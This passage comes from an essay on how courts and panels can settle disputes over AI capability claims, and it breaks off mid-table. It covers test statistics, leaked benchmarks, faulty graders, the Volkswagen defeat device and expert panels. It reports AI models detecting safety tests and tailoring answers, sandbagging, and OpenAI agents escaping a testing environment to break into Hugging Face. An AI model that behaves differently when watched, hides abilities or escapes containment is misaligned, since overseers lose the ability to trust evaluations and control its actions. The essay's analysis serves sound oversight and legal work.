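1.96² × 0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 1,420 jobs.

Related tasks widen it. Suppose the 200 jobs come from 20 programs, with ten jobs from each. A model that understands a program will tend to do well on all ten, so the ten results carry less information than ten unrelated ones. If the correlation between jobs from the same program is 0.2, the test is worth only

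200 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 71 independent jobs,

and the interval runs from about 73 to 91 percent. An expert who ignores this will sound too certain.

Sellers often make too much of small differences between models. On *APEX Benchmarks*, the company Mercor's ranking of AI agents on office work, Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5 percent, plus or minus 4.7 points, and Opus 5.5 scores 73.5 percent, plus or minus 4.9. These results don't establish that Sonnet is better, but the published margins don't fully settle the question. An expert with the full data could compare the models task by task, which cancels out some of the luck in choosing tasks.

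### What 60 failures prove

A developer may want to prove that its model can't do something. Suppose it tells the regulator that the model failed in all 60 attempts to plan an attack on a power company. If the model's true chance of success is p, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − p)^60. This falls to 5 percent when p is about

3 ÷ 60 = 5 percent.

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. If a model fails all n trials, they can say with 95 percent confidence that its success rate is below about 3 ÷ n.

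A limit of 5 percent may not be low enough. A model with a 1 percent chance of success on each attempt would fail 60 times in a row more often than not, yet an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. The developer would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to lower the limit to 0.1 percent.

The limit also applies only to the way the testers prompted and equipped the model. More attempts with the same basic prompt would lower the limit, but it still wouldn't apply to someone who gives the model a network scanner and asks it to correct its mistakes.

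### Leaked tasks and faulty graders

Statistical margins cover only chance variation, and a test can also be wrong in ways that more tasks won't fix. SWE-bench Verified, once the standard test of AI programming, is a set of 500 real bugs from public Python projects, with automatic tests to check each repair. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create it, declared that the test had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Models had seen some of the problems during training, and many of the automatic tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct repairs.

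Leaks raise scores and overstrict graders lower them, so nobody could tell from a score alone whether it was too high or too low.

An expert can look for several signs that test problems leaked into the model's training data. The model may do much better on problems published before its training than on later ones of similar difficulty. Its score may fall when the tester changes names and numbers that shouldn't matter. Sometimes it reproduces a detail of the official solution that it couldn't have worked out from the problem.

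A faulty grader shows itself differently, for example when every strong model fails the same task, or when a repair that the project's own programmers accepted gets marked as wrong. A small error rate can reverse a close result. Suppose an automatic grader rejects one good repair in 50 and accepts one bad repair in five. A model that really succeeds 79.5 percent of the time would then score

(0.795 × 0.98) + (0.205 × 0.20) ≈ 82 percent.

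With that grader, the sellers' 164 passes would be just what one would expect from a model that misses the target.

Each side will look only for marking mistakes that hurt it, so the sellers will recheck the 36 failures and the buyer the 164 passes. The tester should instead have people recheck a random sample of both passes and failures without knowing the original marks.

### When scores differ from real work

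Even a clean benchmark may measure the wrong thing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do at work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. But when people graded the models' work against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, Fable averaged 82 percent and Astra 65, and none of the six models met the standard.

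Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give several reasons why benchmarks differ from real work. Benchmark designers often prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and they aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than compare models with people. Developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on a benchmark. Epoch's tasks also required models to gather context and choose their own tools.

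The 17-point gap is a reason not to rely on an index, but it is a rough measurement. An October round of the project used just 11 tasks, all from one small research organisation, and earlier versions of the same two models had both scored 65 percent. Another group, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), reached a different ranking in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They used 206 tasks from fields such as law, finance and chip design, and put GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they thought it was bad at software engineering.

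An overall score can hide this kind of unevenness. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that used the overall index to choose a model for maintaining its programs would have picked the weaker of the two for that job. Lee's overall score for Fable 5.1 differs from the 166 that Mantell and Stewart give, so a contract that refers to an index should specify its date and edition.

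Experts hired by opposing sides in a lawsuit can disagree in good faith about which test to use. The judge only has to decide which test is most relevant to the dispute, not which is the best test of AI in general. The sellers of the coding start-up promised software maintenance, so a smaller test on maintenance jobs should count for more than a famous one on mathematics.

In Hong's results, models preferred their own work to better work by people. The other side therefore has good grounds to object if the developer's expert uses the developer's model to grade the answers.

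### Models that suspect a test

Testing assumes that a model behaves in the test roughly as it would in use, and that assumption is getting weaker. In 96 percent of cases in a British government test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers that evaluators expect.

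An alignment evaluation examines how a model tends to behave, for instance whether it stays within its instructions. If a model suspects it is being tested, that casts most doubt on good behaviour in these evaluations. It matters less for success in an ordinary capability test, because a model can't fix a difficult bug merely by noticing that it is being tested. Failures are more doubtful, because a model that suspects a test of its hacking skills might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

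A tester can check a suspicion that a model changed its answers by giving it the same tasks twice, once in an obviously artificial setting and once with realistic files, names and software. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the realistic version's scores are the better evidence. Records of ordinary use provide another comparison.

Extra training can also bring out a hidden ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. Training on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability without the password. The researchers had hidden the abilities themselves, so the result does not show that the method would work on every model that hides an ability on its own. Still, a finding that a model lacks an ability is more convincing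 if the tester has tried this kind of training.

People have more obvious reasons to distort a test. Their incentives depend on the kind of dispute.

| Party | What it may do | How this may show |
|---|---|---|
| A developer that is paid if the model succeeds | Report the best of several runs, or have people finish hard tasks | The logs contain more runs than the report, or some answers take strangely long |
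| A buyer that owes an earnout if the model succeeds | Use a careless prompt, a low token limit or an unnecessary filter | The score jumps under the sellers' settings |
| A developer that wants a regulator to think the model harmless | Train it to fail at dangerous tasks | It fails at those tasks but succeeds at harmless ones that need the same skill |

None of these signs is conclusive. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests as an ordinary safety measure, and a buyer's engineer may just be bad at writing prompts. A court deciding whether the model has the ability can ignore motive and use the better test, but motive matters if the other side alleges fraud or bad faith.

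### How Volkswagen beat the test

The best-known products designed to detect a test are the diesel cars that Volkswagen sold in the United States from 2009 to 2015. Their software recognised the official emissions test, in which a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's notice of violation of September 2015, the software checked the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched the test, it turned the emission controls fully on. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

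Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by testing cars on the road. They put portable instruments in two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW and drove them around California, taking one of the Volkswagens as far as Seattle. In their 2014 report for the International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group, they found that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times, although both had passed in the laboratory. The BMW generally stayed within the limit on the same kinds of road, so neither the instruments nor American driving conditions could explain the Volkswagens' results.

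This established what the cars did, but not why. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall meant to solve the problem. California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found they still exceeded the limit. It then varied the laboratory test to find what triggered the change. The regulators refused to approve the 2016 models without an explanation, and in September 2015 Volkswagen admitted it had installed the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing cars using false statements, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Prosecutors had internal documents and the cooperation of employees, so they could prove intent as well as excess emissions.

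An AI tester can copy the method by comparing results from the official test with those from realistic use, changing one condition at a time, and including as a control a model that has no reason to behave differently. Proving intent would be harder. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the test detection into the software, where investigators could look for it. A language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and an expert cannot find this behaviour by reading the model's weights. In a contract dispute, the buyer may only have to prove that the model performs differently in the test and in real use. To prove fraud, the buyer would also need messages or testimony showing that the developer knew about the difference.

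The comparison is also limited by who controls the product being tested. The researchers could measure exhaust gas with their own instruments wherever they drove. But when a model runs only on its developer's servers, an outside tester depends on the developer to supply the same version that customers use.

### Checking a result and checking how it came about

Sometimes the court can check what the model produced instead of testing the model. Suppose a contract pays $5 million if a model proves a named mathematical conjecture. The developer can submit the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program checks every logical step. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether the model detected signs of a test, was trained on similar problems or failed a thousand times first.

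A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the conjecture the parties meant, and that the proof doesn't assume anything it should have proved. These checks are usually much easier than reading a long proof. But Lean doesn't show whether the model found the argument alone, copied it from an unpublished manuscript or followed a mathematician's outline. If the contract is for a proof produced "without human help", the parties also need records of the work.

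A dispute in biology shows how one of the two kinds of claim can be true without the other. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its model Claude had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

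Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't read them, according to the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026). If so, that answers the suspicion that the Copenhagen team's work leaked. But it doesn't rule out Mestre's own explanation, because Anthropic's researchers could have steered the agents towards the right place without seeing that work.

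Other laboratories can check whether the system is real by looking for the same genes in the same databases and testing what the enzymes do, which was still unknown in early October. Their results would not show whether Claude led the discovery, so the parties to such a dispute could agree on the biology and still disagree about the AI's role.

To judge whether Claude led the work, an expert would need the instructions people gave the agents, the order of the agents' searches, the leads that people dropped or pursued, and any earlier runs that found nothing. The expert could then mark each important decision as a person's or Claude's. The parties would have to agree on what "led" means, because a biologist who chose the database and the type of enzyme to look for may have made the most valuable contribution with two sentences of instructions.

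It would also help if the expert reran the search several times, giving the same release of Claude the same databases and only a general instruction, and counted how often it found the system. The release would have to predate the announcement and have no internet access, because otherwise the discovery could appear in its training data or search results.

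## Using neutral experts and specialist panels

In American lawsuits, each side usually chooses and pays its own expert to run such tests, and can quietly drop a candidate whose first opinion is unhelpful. Suppose 17 of 20 qualified engineers think a coding model met its target and three think it didn't. Each side needs only one engineer who agrees with it, so the judge hears one expert for each view and may conclude that the field is evenly divided.

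Party experts have time to learn the product and a strong reason to find each other's mistakes. But a judge who can't tell which of them is right may want other help.

| Arrangement | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint questioning | Both sides' experts list where they agree, then answer the judge and each other in one session | A confident speaker may do better than a more careful one |
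| Court-appointed expert | The judge chooses a specialist, whom both sides can question | Jurors may simply defer to the expert |
| Special master | An outsider hears evidence and recommends findings | The judge may have to go over the same ground again |
| Technically trained judge | A scientist or engineer sits on the bench and votes | Nobody can cross-examine a judge |
| Standing panel | The same specialists follow a matter for years | They may defend what they approved earlier |

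Australian courts developed the joint questioning of experts, which lawyers call "hot-tubbing", and English judges now use it too. The experts normally meet beforehand without the lawyers and write down what they disagree about and why. This would suit AI cases well, because two experts who got different scores by using different token limits would probably discover the reason at their first meeting.

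A special master can hold hearings and call witnesses but may still lack key evidence. The master in the *Newman* case submitted his report before anyone had independently tested the energy machine. In Germany's Federal Patent Court, scientists and engineers sit as judges alongside legally trained judges. That works because patents fall into stable fields such as chemistry, but a judge who left machine learning research five years ago might know little about how to elicit a current model's abilities.

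The 2002 settlement of the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft created a standing panel of three software experts. Each side chose one member, and those two chose the third. The panel could inspect Microsoft's source code and investigate complaints, but neither side could use its findings as evidence in court. That restriction probably made Microsoft more willing to cooperate, but a serious dispute would have required new experts.

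### Why American judges rarely appoint experts

Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a judge appoint an expert with or without suggestions from the parties. The expert must report their findings to both sides, and either side can question the expert under oath. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, in shares the judge sets.

Few judges use this power. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging of the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, published the main survey in 1993. Of the 431 judges who replied, 86 (20 percent) had appointed an expert under the rule, about half of them only once. Yet 87 percent thought such experts could be helpful in at least some cases.

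Judges told the researchers that they saw an appointment as an extraordinary step and preferred to let the parties present their own evidence. They also had trouble finding neutral candidates and arranging payment, and often realised only shortly before trial that they needed help. The experts they did appoint had great influence. The result was consistent with the expert's advice in 56 of the 58 cases for which judges gave an answer, so appointing the wrong person may decide the case.

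No later national survey of federal judges appears to match this one, so the current rate is unknown. Individual judges have used neutral experts in technology cases. In Oracle's suit against Google over Android, Judge William Alsup appointed an economist to estimate damages after Oracle's expert had put them in the billions. In 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered a technical committee to help carry out his remedies in the government's search monopoly case against Google.

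### The breast implant panel

In the 1990s, tens of thousands of American women sued the makers of silicone breast implants. Many claimed that leaking silicone had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue, such as lupus. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama was handling the federal cases together before trial, and in 1996 he decided to appoint a single national panel to examine the science for all of them.

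Pointer asked a separate committee to find candidates and let both sides comment on them. Many specialists had already worked for one side or had ties to an implant maker. That October he appointed four scientists: Betty Diamond for immunology, Barbara Hulka for epidemiology, Nancy Kerkvliet for toxicology and Peter Tugwell for rheumatology. None had specialized in implants, so they had to learn the literature first. They reviewed more than 2,000 documents and heard the parties' experts at public hearings.

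The panel took about two years, cost roughly $800,000 and reported at the end of 1998. Each scientist wrote one chapter. They found no good evidence that implants caused the immune and connective tissue diseases in question. Hulka's team combined the results of earlier studies and later published the analysis. In that analysis, women with implants had about 0.8 times other women's risk of a definite connective tissue disease, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.6 to just over 1, where 1 means no difference in risk.

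The women's lawyers then learned that Tugwell had asked implant makers to sponsor a conference and had dealt with one of them, Bristol-Myers Squibb, over research while he was on the panel. They asked Pointer to reject the report. He refused because he found no sign that these contacts had affected Tugwell's work. The sums were small, but the problem arose after the panel had done most of its checks on members' interests.

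Both sides questioned the four scientists on video, so lawyers could play the recordings at trials around the country. The report weakened the remaining claims and encouraged settlements. But it came too late for much of the litigation. The largest manufacturer, Dow Corning, had filed for bankruptcy in 1995, and other makers had already agreed to pay many of the women.

Judge Robert Jones in Oregon moved faster. In 1996 he appointed four technical advisers, had them question the experts at a hearing, and ruled by December that the women's evidence on disease was inadmissible. But he delayed the effect of his ruling until Pointer's panel had reported.

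The panel's report did not settle whether implants could rupture or cause scarring, because Pointer had not asked about that. It also did not cover a rare lymphoma that the FDA linked to implants in 2011. The findings of a panel on AI capability would also be limited to the questions it received and the evidence available at the time, and they would probably go out of date much sooner.

### Engineers beside a lawyer

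Technical experts have long helped decide disputes over nuclear licences in the US. A 1962 law allows the government to send these disputes to a board of three. One member must have experience of running hearings, and the other two must have technical or other suitable qualifications. Typically the chair is a lawyer and the other two are scientists or engineers. All three question witnesses and vote, and the board gives written reasons. The losing side can appeal to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and then to a court.

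One such board had to decide whether a company could store used nuclear fuel in Skull Valley, Utah, where Air Force F-16s regularly flew overhead. The chance of a serious accident could not exceed one in a million per year. In 2003 the board found that the chance of a plane hitting the site was about four in a million, so it could not approve the licence. The company then argued that most crashes would not break open a storage cask. In 2005 the board accepted this by two votes to one. The dissenter, Peter Lam, was a nuclear engineer, and he specified in his written opinion what the Commission should check.

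The company obtained its licence in 2006, more than eight years after it applied, and never built the site. A frontier AI developer could not wait that long. But the board had a numerical limit to apply, and the company had to prove it met that limit. Few decision-makers in AI disputes have either advantage.

### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a "science court", in which scientists would argue opposite sides of a disputed public question, such as whether a food additive was dangerous, and cross-examine each other. The judges would be scientists from neighbouring fields, who could follow the evidence but had no stake in the result. They would publish findings of fact and leave policy to politicians. A presidential advisory group developed the plan in 1976 and recommended testing it.

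Critics doubted that anyone could separate the facts from the policy. For example, how much evidence a scientist demands before calling an additive safe depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. Whoever wrote the question could also influence the result. Other critics feared that an official verdict would discourage further research, or that courtroom tactics would reward good debaters.

Minnesota's governor, Rudy Perpich, tried to arrange such a court in 1977 for a dispute over a high-voltage power line. Farmers along the route wanted the court to consider whether the line was needed, as well as its health effects. The two sides could not agree on terms, and the hearing never took place.

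The Minnesota dispute suggests that a panel is most likely to work when the parties have to take part and someone else has already defined the question. A court can meet both conditions. In the power-network case, it can order the developer to appear and tell the panel whether "amateur" means a person with no training or a computer science student. The panel then only has to decide what such a person could do.

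### Finding people who are both qualified and independent

The breast implant panel could recruit from university departments that had never taken money from an implant maker. Finding such independent experts is much harder with frontier models, because even testers who have never worked for a developer may depend on one for model access, computing power or research grants.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. He compared them to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR was too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it shares a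 research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

It is reasonable to object to experts with ties to AI laboratories, but excluding them all would leave few people who know how a frontier model behaves. A retired professor with no such ties might accept a poor test because it resembled the tests used ten years earlier. A panel could instead include a few specialists who have disclosed their ties, alongside members without ties from neighbouring fields such as statistics or computer security.

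The methods are also unsettled. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against talk of "auditing" a risk that nobody has an accepted way to measure. Financial auditors can at least apply accounting rules. Companies also seldom make claims about losing control of AI that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its August 2026 *Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their developers did not intend. The argument relied partly on the claim that the models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Anthropic listed as a limitation that this claim could be wrong.

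*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk from misalignment was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

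In a lawsuit, a developer could quote the agreement in this review, and its opponent could quote the criticism. A judge should ask what the conclusion depends on. If the risk was low because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, the finding applies to the July models and gives little information about stronger ones.

The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues said that it redacted nothing and that they changed no conclusions.

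METR then gained much better access. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and could not veto publication of their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Much of the removed evidence was open to several interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

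Better access informed the evaluators more than it informed readers, who could not see the material Anthropic had redacted. A court could not treat such an assessment like ordinary expert evidence unless the other side's expert could also see that material, perhaps under a protective order. The evaluators did secure a useful right to disclose whether their findings depended on anything redacted.

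METR's ties to Anthropic do not seem to have stopped it from criticising the company. In its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Whether they had crossed it is a capability question with consequences, and Anthropic and METR could not settle it even with extensive data.

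### The cryptography panel

A discovery in mathematics was easier for outside reviewers to assess. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers with results that an internal Claude model had found on lattice cryptography. This kind of cryptography relies on hard problems about regular grids of points and is meant to withstand future quantum computers. According to The Record, one paper describes a new attack, the other three support the security of some lattice systems, and Anthropic had the proofs checked by computer in Lean.

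In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography*, a panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (November 2026), found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the American standards for exchanging keys and signing documents. The panel expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to codes designed to resist quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, said in *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (3 December 2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

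With machine-checked proofs, the panel could concentrate on what the results meant for codes in use, which many cryptographers can assess without knowing how Claude found the attack. METR's reviewers, by contrast, had to judge how models might behave in situations nobody had observed, using records that one company controlled.

The forecast that the attack will improve deserves more caution than the finding about today's standards. If a bank and a software supplier disagreed about whether a product was secure when the panel reported, the finding would be directly relevant. The forecast would matter more in a dispute over a contract that promised security for ten years.

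### How often specialists agree

Experts can disagree even when they have no conflicts of interest and see the same evidence. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had AI models choose between two AI safety proposals in each of 92 pairs, and compared the choices with experts' labels. They report that the best model matched the labels 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and estimate that humans would match them 77 percent of the time.

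Suppose each member of a panel matches the label 77 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two members would then give the same answer in only

0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 65 percent

of cases. A majority of five would do much better than one member, matching the label in

0.77⁵ + (5 × 0.77⁴ × 0.23) + (10 × 0.77³ × 0.23²) ≈ 92 percent

of cases. But if the five trained in the same laboratory and always made the same mistakes, they would do no better than one. This is a practical reason to choose members with different backgrounds, besides any concern about bias.

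The labels are experts' opinions, so an answer that matches them may still be wrong. Choosing the more promising proposal is also a matter of taste, unlike counting correct invoice fields. Experts should agree more often when they have a precise test to apply.

### Challenging an official finding in Europe

A public authority may also make the first finding, leaving the developer to challenge it. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the developer then has the burden of proving that its model is an exception.

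The European Commission can also designate a smaller model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission chooses the panel's experts for their knowledge and their independence from AI providers. They can send an alert, with the facts and their reasons, when they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The Commission still decides whether to classify the model, but an alert allows it to start using its powers, which include asking for documents, testing the model and appointing independent experts to test it.

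A designated developer can ask the Commission to reconsider, but only after six months and only by giving objective, detailed and new reasons. Better evidence about the same facts may not be enough. The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within about two months.

EU judges decide questions of law for themselves, but they review complex technical assessments for manifest error rather than redoing them. Since a 2005 merger case, *Commission v. Tetra Laval*, they have also checked whether the evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support the conclusion. A developer would therefore have a better chance by showing that the Commission tested the wrong version of its model than by offering an expert who reads the same scores differently.

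### How far American courts defer to agencies

American judges also tend to defer to agencies on scientific questions. In *Baltimore Gas v. NRDC* (1983), environmentalists challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption and wrote that a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise, at the frontiers of science. The agency had acknowledged the uncertainty and explained why it thought the assumption was reasonable.

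In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a different kind of deference, under which courts had for 40 years accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide what a statute means for themselves, unless Congress has left the choice to the agency. The decision left deference on facts in place. Suppose an American version of the regulator in the power-network case had a statute that let it block any model able to help "an amateur" attack critical infrastructure.

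| Question | Who mainly decides |
|---|---|
| Does "amateur" include a computer science student? | The court |
| Did the regulator's testers complete the attack? | The regulator, if enough evidence supports it |
| Would an amateur have succeeded as well? | The regulator, if it explains its reasoning |
| Is a complete ban better than a warning? | The regulator, within the limits of the statute |

The third answer helps the regulator most, because predictions about amateurs are uncertain and *Baltimore Gas* allows the regulator latitude in making them. But the regulator still needs to address the developer's objection that the testers were professionals, because courts regularly overturn agency decisions that ignore important objections.

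### What California must prove against OpenAI

Most American states have no agency that licenses frontier models, so officials have turned to older laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta's office accuses OpenAI of misleading the public and knowingly testing advanced models without adequate safeguards.

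The state has two main claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. To prove deception, Bonta needs to show that OpenAI's statements about safety were likely to mislead the public, but not that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone or that a particular customer relied on the statements. The second claim is public nuisance, for which he must prove that OpenAI's conduct substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right that the public shares.

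The models' ability to hack will probably be the easiest part to establish, because OpenAI itself announced the break-in. The arguments will be about what OpenAI knew and did beforehand. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI ignored signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack and told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A neutral expert could help the judge decide how a careful developer would have responded to those signs.

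OpenAI replies that every major laboratory faces the same problem, and points to a technical report and a separate independent report that it commissioned. The judge will probably want to know who chose the independent investigators and what they could see. The California Attorney General's Office announced a formal demand for documents at the end of September in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). According to Smalley, the state alleges that OpenAI sent little beyond public information and redacted messages.

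The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. It would be $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, and $2.5 billion if it counted a million users who saw a misleading statement.

California also wants a court order that changes how OpenAI works. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes the complaint, in which the state claims that the risk of future harm "is unknown" and blames OpenAI's secrecy. Even if that is true, the judge has little basis for deciding how strict an order should be. Penalties for past statements do not raise this difficulty.

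### Suing before the harm happens

Four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits filed *Irreplaceable Education Fund v. Anthropic* in the same court. They asked for much more than the state did, seeking to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing more advanced AI. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Public Citizen, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, 2026). The suit cites cyberattacks and catastrophic risks (Nagle, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, 2026).

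Private plaintiffs face obstacles that an attorney general does not. Under the Unfair Competition Law, they must have lost money or property themselves. In a public nuisance case, they normally need an injury different in kind from everyone else's, but a danger to all humanity threatens everyone alike. To have standing in federal court, they would also need an actual or imminent injury. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court turned away plaintiffs who feared secret surveillance but could not show that it was "certainly impending".

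The nonprofits suing AI companies also have to prove the risk. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence that AI systems get around safety controls credible but the claims about human extinction speculative. According to the full headline of Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, lawyers are doubtful about such suits.

The standard of proof causes a less obvious problem. Suppose a credible expert testifies that a new model has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. The plaintiffs may be able to prove that this risk exists, but not that the disaster is more likely than not, and a judge asked for an emergency order usually wants to see that serious harm is likely. Yet few people would board an aircraft with a 5 percent chance of crashing. Nuclear law avoids the problem by setting a risk limit in advance and making the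 applicant prove that the risk is below it. A court can hardly invent such a limit for AI in the middle of a lawsuit, so legislators would have to set it.

### A five-member panel

A panel can work faster and more openly than most of those above if its rules are in place before the dispute starts. The following design is for the power-network case, in which a court is reviewing the regulator's decision to block the model and wants to know whether the model can guide an amateur through an attack.

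**Appointment.** The judge defines "amateur" and writes the panel's questions. A national academy of sciences, which keeps a list of willing specialists, proposes three candidates for each of the five seats. Each side may strike one candidate per seat without giving a reason, and the judge chooses from those left. The seats are for a former judge as chair, a specialist in testing AI models, a power-network security engineer, a statistician, and a researcher who studies how untrained people follow instructions. Only the testing specialist needs to come from the small group of people who test frontier models.

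Panel members publish their interests before appointment, including any ties to the developer, its competitors or the regulator. They update these disclosures every month because Tugwell's contacts began after the usual check.

| Tie | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Current job, consulting work or directly held shares | Cannot serve |
| Job with one of them in the past two years | Cannot serve |
| Research grant or free computing power in the past three years | Must disclose; the judge decides |
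| Close friends or former students on the staff | Must disclose; either side can object |
| Published opinion on this model | Cannot serve |
| Published opinion on AI risk in general | Must disclose |

Members also agree not to work for any of these organisations for a year afterwards.

For each question, the panel gives an answer, a probability, the evidence that mattered most and any test that might change its mind. The parties can correct factual errors in a draft but cannot veto anything. A sealed annex, which both sides' approved experts can read, contains any details that would help an attacker. The public version marks every finding that depends on the annex.

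**Dissent.** Members vote separately and sign their opinions. The same opinions can produce opposite results depending on which vote decides the outcome, so the rules must settle that in advance. Suppose the members vote as follows.

| Member | Does the model give working instructions? | Could an amateur carry out working instructions? | Can the model guide an amateur through the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
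| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | No |
| D | No | Yes | No |
| E | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | No, 4–1 |

If the judge combined the majority answers to the first two questions, the judge would conclude that the model is dangerous, although four of the five members think it is not. In this design, the panel's answer is its vote on the last question. The report also includes the votes on the other questions, so that the judge can see that B and C disagree with D and E about why the attack would fail.

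**Deadline.** The panel has 90 days.

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
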